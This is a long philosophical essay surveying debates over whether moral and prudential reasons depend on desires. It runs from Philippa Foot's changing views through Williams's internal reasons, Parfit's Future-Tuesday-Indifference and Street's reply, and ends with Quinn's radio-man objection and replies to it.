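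According to Hooker, Foot thought it silly to call a wicked man irrational as if we could thereby "hit him where it will hurt". Hooker rightly answers that the charge could be pointless and still be true. A man who does not care about reasons will not mind hearing that he has ignored one. Foot therefore cannot defend her definition of irrationality by saying that the amoralist would not care about the charge, but this does not show that the definition is wrong.

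### An army of volunteers

Foot argues that people can be truly good even if moral reasons depend on desires. The objection is that we do not call a man honest if he tells the truth only because it benefits him, and Kant thought that the only alternative to acting out of respect for the moral law was acting for one's own pleasure or happiness. Foot replies that Kant was mistaken about human beings. A man may want another person's suffering to end without wanting praise for ending it or the pleasure of being helpful. His desire then has the same aim as charity, so it is no accident that it leads him to act charitably.

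Justice and honesty are harder to explain this way, because a just act may benefit nobody, as when Hume's honest man returns a fortune to a miser. Foot suggests that a just man may love truth and liberty and want everyone to be treated with a certain respect. An honest man may want to live openly with his neighbours, and so care about not deceiving them even when no harm would follow.

This seems a good description of many honest people. Kant would object that someone who lacks these desires ought to have them. Foot replies that he morally ought to, but that this only repeats the moral judgement. If we mean an "ought" that does not belong to morality, prudence, etiquette or any other system, she does not understand what we are saying. On her view, a good man cares about suffering, but not because he ought to.

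Smith (1989) takes philosophers like Foot to hold that moral education gives many people both moral beliefs and a desire to do what they believe they should. That would explain why moral judgements usually motivate people, though they need not. But the good man in Foot's article has more direct desires, such as for his neighbour's recovery or a prisoner's release. If he wanted only to do what he should, he would be closer to Kant's dutiful man.

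Foot knows that this will frighten readers, since people can stop caring. She reminds them of the siege of Leningrad, when for years only the inhabitants' loyalty to the city kept the Germans out. Any of them might have lost that loyalty, but the thought did not trouble them. Perhaps, she says, we should think of ourselves as volunteers who have joined together to fight for liberty and justice.

The example may reassure people who already care about justice, but it offers much less to victims of injustice. A prisoner wants to say that his torturer has a reason to stop now, whatever the torturer cares about. Foot can say that the torture is wicked and that other people have reason to prevent it, but not that the torturer himself must have a reason to stop, unless stopping would be better for him.

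### What Foot gave up, and what she kept

In a footnote, Foot retracts the claim that virtue must benefit the agent, but says she believes the rest of "Moral Beliefs" can stand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she had simply come to think that she did not need her old defence of justice.

Foot still thinks that human good and harm limit what can count as a moral view. In 1972 she accepts that facts settle what is just, but rejects the once natural inference that everyone who knows those facts must have reason to be just. The amoralist can understand exactly why a judgement is correct, and be unable to dispute it, without having any reason to act on it.

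Foot also continued to think that self-interest gives people reasons whatever they want, and many readers missed this. *Good Things*, a review of her work in the London Review of Books, says that on her account we find reasons only by looking into a person's actual desires. In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith argued against her that claims about reasons cannot all be hypothetical imperatives, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she agreed. Foot was partly to blame for the confusion. In a later passage quoted in the online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she says she had held "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action" and had taken for granted that reasons had to be based on desires.

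The qualification "more or less" matters because Foot (1972), in *Reasons for Action and Desires*, discusses a reason that does not depend on a desire. A man goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. We can certainly say that he wants to avoid being hungry, but Foot denies that this want gives him his reason to shop. She relies on an argument from Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970).

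Nagel distinguishes unmotivated desires, which come over us as hunger does, from motivated desires, which we arrive at by thinking about what to do. As in his reply about noticing someone's pain, the desire need not come first. If the thought that I will be hungry tomorrow sends me to the shops, it follows from this alone that I want not to be hungry. Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel* quotes Foot's conclusion that "want" here indicates only the direction of a person's motivation. Foot says that wanting in this sense cannot create a reason for acting.

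If she is right, the reason to shop comes from tomorrow's hunger. A man who gives no thought to tomorrow has the same reason to shop as everyone else, and is irrational if he ignores it.

### Tomorrow's hunger and the neighbour's

Suppose a man knows that he will be hungry tomorrow, and so will the old woman next door, who cannot leave her house. According to Foot, he has a reason to buy food for himself even if he does not care about tomorrow, but he has a reason to buy food for her only if he cares about her or about something else that feeding her would serve. This raises the question of why reason should require him to care about his own future but not about his neighbour.

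Nagel wanted to show that we can have reason to help other people whatever we desire, and he used our concern for our own future as the model. If my hunger tomorrow can give me a reason to act today without a present desire, another person's hunger might do so too. Foot accepted Nagel's account of prudence but not his conclusion about altruism.

The man already knows the obvious difference, that he himself will be hungry tomorrow while the other hunger will be his neighbour's, and it does not move him. Foot's earlier argument about hands and eyes is more helpful, since people who want anything at all have reason to look after whatever they need in order to get it. But because that argument starts from what people want, it would not give this man a reason to avoid being hungry on Tuesday if all his wants will be over by Monday night.

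Hooker supports this point with two examples. Ms Jones smokes heavily, gets little pleasure from it and could quit without much discomfort. She does not care about her future, but it would be prudent of her to stop. Hooker thinks it would be very odd to add that she has no prudential reason to stop, and a prudential reason is obviously a reason. Mr Smith tortures children for fun. Morality requires him to stop whether or not he wants to. Hooker says we can hardly deny that he has a moral reason to stop, and a moral reason is also a reason.

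Foot answers the case of Mr Smith by comparing morality with etiquette. If the rules of etiquette require me to write "Mr Brown accepts with pleasure", we might say that I have an etiquette reason to write it, but this means only that etiquette requires it. "Moral reason" could likewise mean only that morality requires something. But an indifferent smoker could say the same about "prudential reason". Ms Jones might admit that smoking is imprudent, as the amoralist admits that cheating is wrong, and ask why she should care. The comparison with etiquette doesn't explain why her question is foolish and his is not.

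A thoroughgoing follower of Hume avoids the problem by making both kinds of reason depend on desire. Nagel objected to this too. He imagined someone with a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow. If every present desire gives us a reason, this one does, but Nagel thought it clearly irrational to act on it. The follower of Hume cannot simply ignore present desires about the future, because he needs them to explain why prudent people save money and see dentists. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) argues that a desire-based theory can account for both the persimmon case and prudence. Such a theory treats the two hungers alike, but then Ms Jones may have no reason to stop smoking. Bernard Williams later defended a desire-based theory that allowed more room for deliberation to change what people want.

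Foot's view in 1972 is therefore only partly Humean. She agrees with Hume that reason does not require us to care about strangers, so a man who would let thousands of them die to save his finger from a scratch is a monster but need not be irrational. She disagrees with Hume about the man who knowingly prefers his own lesser good, because she thinks this man has a reason to choose the greater good whether he wants it or not.

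Her definition of irrational action makes this disagreement look simpler than it is. Taken literally, a man who dies defending his city would count as irrational, because dying is to his disadvantage, even though he may be serving the end he cares about most. She clearly admires such people, so she probably means that harm to ourselves always gives us some reason against an action, which other reasons can outweigh. But she does not explain how to weigh a person's interests against his devotion to a cause.

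### McDowell and the virtuous person's view

In "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978), John McDowell turned Foot's account of prudence against her. He argues that when someone acts for the sake of his future, his view of the facts may be enough to show why the action appealed to him. We credit him with a desire for his own future happiness only because we have already accepted that he acted for this reason, so the desire is not something that had to be added to his belief. Foot had said much the same about the man who goes shopping, so she could hardly object.

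McDowell then asks why we should treat a virtuous person differently. If the host of a party keeps telling jokes about a shy man's stammer, one guest might see that the man is miserable and change the subject, while another hears the same jokes and thinks that everyone is having a good time. McDowell would say that we can understand what the first guest did from how she saw the situation, without adding a separate desire to be kind. Pigden quotes McDowell's central claim, that nobody can share a virtuous person's view of what virtue requires "but see no reason to act in that way".

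In McDowell's view, the requirement also "silences" opposing considerations. While the man is being humiliated, the fun of hearing another joke gives the kind guest no reason at all to let the jokes continue, so she does not weigh it against his misery. Bakhurst (2022) explores this idea in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, in a defence of McDowell's position.

McDowell thinks the second guest has missed something, not that he is irrational. The guest may reason perfectly well from what he sees. This is an attractive way to understand callous people. It agrees with Foot that wicked people need not be inconsistent, but denies that moral reasons exist only for people with the right desires.

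McDowell's account is less convincing about people who are cruel on purpose. The host may know better than anyone how much his jokes hurt, because he has been studying the man's face all evening. McDowell can answer that the host, unlike the kind guest, does not see the misery as calling for him to stop. But if seeing it her way already includes being moved by it, McDowell has not explained her action by a view of the facts that someone without her concern could share. A follower of Hume will say that the host and the guest know the same facts but differ in what they want.

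Pigden attacks the argument that McDowell and Foot both took from Nagel. If John is a son, it follows that he has or had parents, but they still helped produce him. Similarly, even if it follows from a man's acting on a belief that he had a certain desire, the desire may still have helped cause the action. Nagel has shown at most that the desire's constant presence does not prove that it helped cause the action.

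Pigden also takes a desire to be a standing state that disposes us to do whatever we believe will bring something about, and to remove what gets in the way. The guest who changed the subject would probably have tried something else if that had failed, perhaps taking the host into the kitchen on some excuse. She was ready to do these things before she heard the first joke. Her readiness looks very much like a desire, and it explains why the man's misery moved her but not the host.

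McDowell could accept that she has this readiness and call it part of her ability to see what matters. The two sides would then agree about what moved her, but not about whether the host has a reason to stop. Pigden thinks the host has none if he lacks the desire and his hard-heartedness is not a failure of reasoning. But this assumes that a man who is unmoved by a reason he has must be irrational, which McDowell rejects. He thinks people can be blind to reasons they have, just as they can be blind to other things in front of them.

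Pigden's objection nevertheless matters for Foot, because her case for prudence rests on the same argument from Nagel. If Nagel's argument is sound, she needs to explain why it applies to a man's own hunger tomorrow but not to his neighbour's hunger. If it fails, she loses her argument that the man who goes shopping has a reason that does not depend on what he wants. She later stopped treating prudence and morality differently, partly because of McDowell's criticisms and partly because of a challenge from Quinn, and argued that the two have the same standing as sources of reasons.

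## Desire-based theories and strange but consistent desires, 1979–2009

Foot thought in 1972 that our own interests give us reasons whatever we want, and that other people's interests do not. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams treats the two alike, arguing that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motives he already has. He accepts the implication that a patient who needs medicine has no reason to take it if he has no interest in his health and would still have none after careful thought. Williams adds that we hardly ever know that someone is like this. When we tell a man who dismisses his illness that he has reason to take his medicine, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

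### Reasons that start from existing motives

On the simplest desire-based theory, I have a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of my desires. Williams calls this model "sub-Humean", since Hume's own views were more complex, and gives a counterexample. A man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, we can explain what he did by what he wanted and believed, and he acted rationally given his belief. But it would be very odd to say that he had a reason to drink petrol, and Williams concludes that he only thought he had one. A desire gives no reason if it rests on a false belief, or if the person is wrong about what would satisfy it.

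People can also have reasons they don't know about. If a woman on a train longs to see an old friend who, unknown to her, is in the next carriage, she has a reason to go there.

Williams counts as motives some things that most of us would not call desires, such as loyalties, long-term projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to value some things above others. He thinks none of these has to be selfish. Deliberating from them involves more than finding means to an end. Someone who wants to train as a doctor and sail round the world may work out which to do first, and someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would count as entertaining, not just how to bring it about.

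Deliberation can also change what people want. A man who longs to be a lighthouse keeper may never have pictured a wet February with nobody to talk to, and may lose the desire when he does. Imagination can give people new desires too. Williams declines to draw a line between this kind of rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and thinks a good theory of practical reasoning should leave the boundary unclear.

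Deliberation can therefore correct many desires, but only through something else in the person's own mind, such as a belief that turns out to be false or another desire that matters more to him. It doesn't require anyone to judge that keeping a lighthouse is not worth wanting. If the man fully imagines February there and still wants to go, his desire passes the test. So does the desire of a man who enjoys tormenting others, if he already knows exactly what it is like for them and has no other motive that would turn him against it.

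### Owen Wingrave and the charge of irrationality

Williams takes his main example from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and even if he deliberated well, nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family might know this and still say that there is a reason for him to join. Williams calls this an external reason statement, because its truth is supposed not to depend on Owen's motives. An internal reason statement would be false if Owen had no suitable motive.

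Bernard Williams's argument against external reasons begins from the idea that a reason must be something a person could act on, and so must be able to explain an action. If the family's claim that Owen has a reason to enlist is true, it was already true while he had no wish to enlist, so its truth alone cannot explain his enlisting. His coming to believe the claim might explain it, but a man who believes that family honour is a reason to enlist already has a motive for enlisting. A defender of external reasons therefore has to explain how Owen could come to hold that belief when he starts with no wish to enlist.

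Owen Wingrave would have to acquire the motive to enlist because he was considering the matter correctly, not just because his family's speeches swept him away. Williams takes this to mean that Owen would reach the motive by deliberating rationally, whatever his motives were at the start. But then he has no existing motive from which he could reason his way to enlisting, since if he had one, he would have had an internal reason all along.

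John McDowell objected in 1995 that people can come to see things correctly without deliberation. A person may learn what is good in difficult music by living with it, even if no argument would have persuaded her. Owen could similarly undergo something like a conversion, and might afterwards be right to say that he had been blind to a reason. This is a good reply to Williams's argument, though it does not help us tell whether a conversion has improved someone's judgment or distorted it.

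McDowell does not claim that Owen was irrational before he changed, which is the claim Williams most wanted to resist. Williams says we can sensibly call a person cruel, selfish or imprudent. But he thinks we are bluffing if we also call the person irrational for ignoring considerations he could not reach from his own motives. Williams remarks that irrationality is not usually the trouble with egoists.

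Williams's theory therefore allows rational agents to want almost anything. It may severely limit what a particular person has reason to do, but those limits differ for people with different motives.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that theories of this sort are incomplete. Suppose someone knows all the facts, thinks clearly, and would still rather have the world destroyed than their finger scratched. If reasons depend on what a person would want after ideal deliberation, it would be rational for this person to switch on a Doomsday Machine. A defender may say that nobody thinking clearly would have this preference. Parfit replies that if this is true by definition, the defender has already decided which desires are irrational. If it is a prediction about people, it may be false, and a complete theory should still explain what would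 be wrong with the preference if somebody had it. Hume's followers can avoid this dilemma by accepting the conclusion, as Hume did.

Parfit does not consider most odd desires irrational. He discusses Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket, just because he likes the idea, and calls it "an excellent whim". He also doesn't think that anyone needs a reason to love cold showers or to hate the squeak of chalk. He thinks it is most plausible to call people's desires irrational when they are choosing between pains they will have to suffer.

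His best-known example, which Nick Bostrom later used in writing about artificial intelligence, is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man cares in the ordinary way about all his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds what happens to him as much as anyone would. He knows that the pain will be just as bad and that he will be the one to suffer it, and he attaches no religious or other meaning to the day.

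We can check whether his preferences are coherent with a simple example. Suppose that on Monday a hospital offers him an operation that would cause 10 units of pain on Tuesday, 1 on Wednesday or 3 on Thursday. He multiplies each pain by the weight he gives the day, which is 0 for Tuesday and 1 for the others, so the weighted pains are 0, 1 and 3. He prefers Tuesday to Wednesday, Wednesday to Thursday, and Tuesday to Thursday. His preferences are complete, meaning that he can compare any two appointments, and transitive, meaning that if he prefers one to a second and the second to a third, he prefers the first to the third. The same would be true of any list of appointments, because he ranks them by number. He can also rank risky options. A coin toss between Wednesday and Thursday has an average weighted pain of 2, so he ranks it between the two.

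An ordinary patient would score the same appointments 10, 1 and 3, and choose Wednesday. He is no more coherent than Parfit's man, and differs only in the weight he gives to Tuesday.

The man's preferences do conflict over time. At midnight on Monday, the score of the Tuesday operation jumps from 0 to 10, and he wishes he had chosen Wednesday. If the hospital charged a pound for each change, he would pay on Monday to move from Wednesday to Tuesday, and again on Tuesday to move back. But his preferences are coherent on each day and change overnight, like those of someone who gladly books the dentist for next month and then cancels on the morning of the appointment. Both would violate a requirement that preferences agree over time, but someone who was indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while suffering it would not.

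Parfit objects to the man's reason for his preference rather than to its coherence. The man prefers the worse of two pains only because it will be on a Tuesday, which Parfit says is no reason to prefer it. Parfit compares him with a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. That man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months, since he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Another imaginary man gives generously to the victims of any fire or flood within a mile of his home, but cares little about people a quarter of a mile further away. Parfit thinks all three men are irrational because they draw an arbitrary line.

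Parfit explains that he is stretching the word "irrational" to cover anything open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He also says that a man who cares about nobody else is deplorable but may not be irrational. So the charge of arbitrariness applies to a man who helps only people within a mile, but not to one who helps nobody. Nor would it apply to someone who did not care about any of his future pains, though Parfit could still object that such a man had no reason to choose the worse of two pains.

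On Williams's view, Parfit's man may have no reason on Monday to avoid agony on Tuesday. Harrison and Craig (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Internal and external reasons*, explain that for Williams I have reason to treat the distant future as equal to the near future only if I happen to have a prudential psychology. Many people find this hard to believe in the case of agony. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*, discusses Parfit's wider objection that theories which ground our reasons in our attitudes cannot account for our intuitions about the future.

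### Street's reply

Sharon Street answered Parfit in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She argued that we find it easy to call the man irrational because we have hardly begun to imagine him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, describes two ways she fills in the story.

If the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves work against each other. On Monday he arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost as if someone else took over his body every Tuesday. Our unease may then be a moral complaint that the man on Monday is hurting someone against that person's will.

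Alternatively, he may stay indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy and asks us to imagine his Tuesdays. He feels the surgeon's knife but remains calm, perhaps like a Buddhist monk who walks over hot coals, detached from the pain. He does not suffer as we would, so it looks quite sensible for him to have his operation on a Tuesday.

The post argues that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he might notice that he no longer minded pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He is avoiding suffering, as everyone else does. The critic instead imagines a man whose pains feel the same every day and who cares about the day as such. Suppose Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when a machine will make him believe it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday,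 he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

This seems right about Indy, but the critic has no argument that Parfit's man is irrational, only the intuition that he is. Street gives some reason to doubt that intuition, because whenever we add a detail that would help us understand the man, he is no longer the man Parfit described. Perhaps we have noticed only that we cannot understand him, which is a different fault. Even that is not certain, because Anscombe asked what a person sees in the thing he wants, and Parfit's man does not want agony on Tuesday but just does not mind the prospect of it.

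### Maurice stays at home

In "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993), John Broome argued that unless some preferences are irrational in themselves, coherence requirements rule out nobody's preferences, whether those of Parfit's man or anyone else's. A moderate Humean, in Broome's sense, accepts coherence requirements but no other rational limits on preference, whereas an extreme Humean does not accept even these.

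In Broome's example, Maurice is offered two options at a time. He prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, and staying at home to visiting Rome, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences seem circular, and a moderate Humean will want to call them irrational.

Maurice can explain his preferences, however. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather visit Rome. Sightseeing bores him, so he would rather stay at home. But he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. For him, staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains are different outcomes. With four outcomes instead of three, his preferences are consistent. From best to worst, he ranks staying at home after turning down Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home after turning down the mountains.

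But anyone can use this defence. Suppose that Maurice's brother makes the same three choices and has no worries about cowardice. He too can point out that staying at home was a different outcome each time, because he had turned down a different trip. If any difference is enough to make two outcomes distinct, then nobody's preferences are ever circular, and transitivity rules out nothing. Broome thinks it can rule something out only if we say that certain differences do not justify a preference. It would be irrational, for example, to care which trip one had turned down if it made no other difference. But a moderate Humean cannot say this, because it is a rational limit on what people may care about.

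The Humean can answer that two outcomes are different if the person cares about the difference. Maurice does and his brother does not, so the brother is incoherent, and we can say so without telling him what he ought to care about. Broome foresaw this answer and pointed out that Maurice never gets to choose between his two ways of staying at home, since which one is open to him depends on which trip he was offered. A preference between them therefore never shows up directly in his choices. If we can credit the brother with any hidden preference that makes his choices consistent, transitivity again rules out nothing.

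But there is other evidence of what people care about. Maurice would be relieved to hear that the climbing party was full, because he could then stay at home without feeling like a coward. His brother, who prefers mountaineering to staying at home and feels no shame, ought to be disappointed. If he is, we have good reason to think he does not care which trip he missed. To say that he cares in some way that never shows would be a wild guess. Lewis's presumption about what people are likely to want is enough to exclude such guesses, but it is a rule for interpreting people and does not forbid them to care about strange things.

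I think this answer works, though it makes the requirement weaker than many people expected. Someone whose choices do not fit his other concerns can violate transitivity. But a man who sincerely minded which trip he had turned down would be coherent, even if he could not say why. So would a man who discounts what happens on Tuesdays, unless we add, as Parfit does, that it is irrational to care which day of the week it is.

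### Must we have reasons for our ends?

Christine Korsgaard attacked the moderate position on different grounds. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, published in 1997 in the collection that Cullity and Gaut introduced, she argued that we cannot be required to take the means to our ends unless other principles direct us to adopt certain ends.

A man says he intends to count the blades of grass on the north lawn, then stays in bed. If his end is simply whatever he wants most at the time, we might say that his end was to stay in bed and that he took effective means to it. On that account nobody could ever fail to pursue his ends, so the requirement to take the means to one's ends would not guide anyone. Counting the grass must therefore be his end whether or not he gets up. Korsgaard thinks he has to see it as something he has reason to do. Otherwise he could drop it as soon as it became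 a nuisance, and we could not object.

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that we aren't rationally required to take the means to something we merely happen to desire. Someone with a sudden urge to throw his hat into the river isn't irrational for not walking to the bridge. But Wallace thinks this fits badly with another way we tend to think about instrumental rationality. A burglar may have decided long ago that burglary is a worthless way to live. If he sets out to rob a house and knowingly leaves his tools behind, there still seems to be something wrong with how he is going about it.

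The burglar example suggests an answer to Korsgaard. The requirement may forbid only the combination of keeping the plan and staying in bed, since the man can meet it by either getting up or giving up his plan. This answer requires us to distinguish an intention from an urge, but not to find a reason for counting grass. Similarly, we can tell a man that his beliefs contradict each other without knowing which is false.

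A more radical answer denies that there is any such requirement. In *Against All Reason*, Stephen Finlay says that a satisfactory instrumental norm must be one that we could reasonably expect people to follow but that they could also violate. He argues that no version, including Korsgaard's, meets both conditions. Anyone who accepts this has no desire-independent norm to explain and is close to the extreme position that Millgram finds in Hume's *Treatise*.

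Even if Korsgaard is right that we must see some reason for our ends, her argument about means does not by itself limit what those ends can be. The grass-counter can sincerely think that counting is worth his while. To exclude cruel or pointless ends, Korsgaard needs her separate argument, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), that anyone who values anything must value humanity in himself and in other people. G. A. Cohen replied in the same book that a Mafioso might be just as committed to the code of his gang. Korsgaard's argument about means does not show what is wrong with the Mafioso.

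### Would fully rational people agree?

Michael Smith begins from the way people argue about morality. In his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a 1989 symposium with David Lewis and Mark Johnston, he considers Foot's comparison between moral people and the defenders of Leningrad. The defenders could only have explained why they loved their own city and not Berlin by saying that they grew up there, so it would have been absurd for them to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. People who fight for justice think that it deserves their devotion, and that someone who cares only about himself is making a mistake. Smith thinks they would rightly panic if they discovered that their concern for justice was also just a result of their upbringing, because they would then have no more right to disapprove of a selfish person than the defenders had to disapprove of the Berliner.

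Smith concludes that we think of moral reasons as reasons that would convince any rational creature. Simon Blackburn had mocked the hope of proving that nasty people are unreasonable as "the holy grail of moral philosophy", and said that such people may simply be selfish or malignant. Smith replies that being malignant already involves being insensitive to good reasons.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith turned this into a theory on which I have reason to do what I would want myself to do, in my actual circumstances, if I were fully rational. He thinks reasons are the same for everyone in the same circumstances, so if there are such reasons, fully rational people would converge in their desires about what to do in those circumstances. A fully rational person knows the relevant facts and has made her desires as coherent and unified as she can. Unifying his desires might lead the man who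 discounts Tuesdays to stop doing so, since "avoid pain" is a simpler aim than "avoid pain except on Tuesdays".

People who tidied up their desires like this might not end up with the same ones. "Ignore my future pain" is simple too, and a man who cares only about himself has, if anything, less tidying to do than someone torn between her children, her work and the poor. Smith does not claim to have settled the matter. In 1989 he argued only that we think of moral requirements as requirements of reason, not that any such requirements exist.

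What a rational person can want therefore depends on whether fully rational people would converge on what to want in the same circumstances. If they would, they would still leave some tastes alone, because what a person enjoys is part of his circumstances. The grass-counter could probably go on wanting to count grass, but a man who enjoyed tormenting others would have to want what everyone else would want in his place. If they would not converge, Smith's account implies that there are no moral reasons of the kind we thought there were, and the tormentor may rationally keep his desire.

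### Reasons from any desires whatever

Mark Schroeder tries to account for reasons that everyone shares without predicting that people's desires will change. On the theory he sets out in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote something they desire. If there will be dancing at tonight's party, that is a reason for Ronnie to go, because he likes dancing, but not for Bradley, who can't stand it.

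Other reasons might not depend on which desires a person has, because almost any desire would supply them. Foot had said this in 1959 of our reason to look after our hands, and Schroeder thinks moral reasons may work the same way. If Katie needs help, that could be a reason for both Ronnie and Bradley to help her, although helping her would promote something different for each of them.

Bradley's reason to help Katie need not be selfish, though it may sound that way. Cullity and Gaut point out that a desire-based theory does not have to put a person's desires into the content of his reasons. Bradley's reason is that Katie needs help, and his desires only explain why her need is a reason for him.

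To make so many reasons available, Schroeder has to count an action as promoting a desire even if it makes the desire only slightly more likely to be satisfied. He accepts the odd result that you have a reason to eat your car, because it contains iron, which your body needs. This reason is so weak that we would normally say there was none. Katie's need must provide a weightier reason than that, so Schroeder denies that a reason is only as strong as the desire behind it or the contribution the action would make. In his view, a reason's weight depends on how much weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, and he tries to explain this correctness in terms of further reasons.

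Schroeder's least convincing claim is that any desire would give someone a reason to help Katie. Everyone who wants anything can use true beliefs and working hands, but someone whose only desire is that Katie should suffer would get nothing from helping her. Schroeder can reply that actual people have many desires, at least one of which would always be enough. But that would show only that people like us share certain reasons, which would not have surprised Hume. Even the grass-counter's case is awkward. If he helps Katie, she may one day help save the park from developers, but this tiny chance does not seem to be the right explanation of why her need counts for him, as it is supposed to be.

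Even if Schroeder's theory succeeds, it does not imply that any final desire is irrational because of its object. On this theory, the man who torments others has a reason to stop, perhaps a strong one, and he would still have it if his desires changed. But he makes no mistake merely in wanting to torment them.

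## Quinn's challenge and Foot's second change of mind, 1992–1995

Defenders of theories that base reasons on desires often say little about what a desire is. The American philosopher Warren Quinn, a friend of Foot's who taught with her in Los Angeles, thought this hid a serious weakness. He also thought these theories made it hard to see why anyone should admire rationality. The essays containing these two arguments came out soon after he died in 1991. Foot said his argument about rationality showed her how to deal with a problem that had defeated her since the 1950s.

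### The man who turns on radios

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear music or the news, and he doesn't mind if the radio isn't tuned to a station. Turning it on is not a means to anything else, so in that respect the state is like a final desire. Quinn can't see how this state gives him any reason to turn on a radio, even one within easy reach.

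The state does explain what he does. Chang, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* (2004), compares such states to that of a drinks machine that releases a can when someone puts in a dollar. The machine's state explains why the can drops out but does not justify it. Similarly, someone who acts on a bare urge to turn on radios is having something like a reflex. Quinn allows that if the man finds it unpleasant to resist the urge, he has a reason to give in, but that reason is the relief he will get.

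Anscombe had doubted whether the man who asked for a pin really wanted it, since he put it down and forgot about it. Quinn's radio man is much more persistent. He might cross a busy road to reach a radio in a shop window, so he is clearly trying to get something. Quinn accepts that the man has a state that makes him do such things, and asks whether that state counts in favour of doing them.

The case causes trouble for desire-based theories if, as a popular account holds, a desire is a state that combines with our beliefs to make us act to bring something about. The radio man is in such a state, since he believes that pressing the switch will turn the radio on, and he presses it. So on this account he wants to turn on radios, and a desire-based theory implies that he has a reason to do it. If he has no reason, either the account of desire or the theory of reasons is wrong.

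As Lenman (2005) explains in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, Quinn does not deny that what we want can make our choices rational, but he objects that his opponents' conception of wanting omits evaluation. A woman who wants to hear a Schubert quintet usually thinks there is something good about it, whereas the radio man sees nothing good about a radio's being on.

A defender of the desire-based theory could add this to the account, but he might then have to give up the theory. If the woman has reason to listen because the music is beautiful, her reason seems to come from the music, and her desire is a response to it. The theory was meant to explain her reason by her desire.

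Quinn's example of the radio man does not show that any final desire is irrational because of its object. Anscombe's Nazi would satisfy Quinn's demand for evaluation, because he sees something in what he is doing. Showing that he has evaluated badly would take a further argument. Hume could agree with everything Quinn says about the radio man. If Cullity and Gaut are right that Hume recognised no normative reasons, he never thought that a passion gave anyone a reason to act on it.

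### What wanting might add

Perhaps the radio man has no desire at all. *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (Copp and Sobel, 2002) describes desire in the Humean tradition as a kind of "caring" about how the world is, and adds that even if desires are complex sets of dispositions, not every such set is a desire. A Humean can therefore say that the radio man doesn't care whether radios are on. He wouldn't be sorry if a power cut silenced every radio in the city, and he doesn't look forward to turning on the next one. If so, a theory that grounds reasons in desires does not imply that he has any reason to press the switch.

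This is a fair answer to the case as Quinn describes it, but we can change the case. Suppose power cuts now upset the man, he lies awake thinking about a silent radio he saw from the bus, and he is glad when somebody switches it on. He now cares about radios by any ordinary test. Quinn could still say the man has no reason to turn them on unless he sees something good in it. Many people will be less sure, because the man has begun to resemble a devoted collector. Our intuitions are also harder to test here, because the man would sleep better if he turned the radio on, and everybody agrees that this is a reason to do it.

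Chang thinks a feeling of attraction is what matters. Sometimes, as she walks down the street, she wants to turn a cartwheel. She doesn't believe she has any reason to do it, and she isn't in the grip of a compulsion she can't control, but the idea appeals to her. Chang thinks that feeling like doing something can be a reason to do it, and that if so, any desire with this sort of feeling can provide a reason, however trivial or important its object. The radio man has no such feeling. Chang's examples of mere urges include an urge to count blades of grass, but Rawls's grass-counter is different because he enjoys the counting.

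Chang only partly supports the desire-based theory, because she thinks that many of our other reasons come from the value of what we want. It is also unclear why a feeling of attraction should give us a reason to act. Shaw (2020), in *Do Affective Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, doubts that how attraction feels explains why it matters to what we should do, and looks instead to the function of such experiences. Some people standing at the edge of a cliff feel drawn towards the drop, but few would count this as even a weak reason to jump. Chang could reply that they feel pulled towards the drop without finding it appealing, but she would then need to say more about how feeling pulled towards something differs from finding it appealing.

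Lenman thinks Quinn went wrong by examining one desire on its own. Human beings have many desires, which form stable patterns. Lenman imagines a man who turns on the radio because he expects to enjoy the music. He also knows that he may come to regret a life without pleasure and that people tend not to like those who never have any fun, and he wants to avoid the regret and the dislike. Each addition is only another desire, yet each makes his behaviour easier to understand. Lenman suggests that reasons are how such patterns of desire appear to the person who has them. A creature whose only desire was to go on eating plankton would probably never form the idea of a reason.

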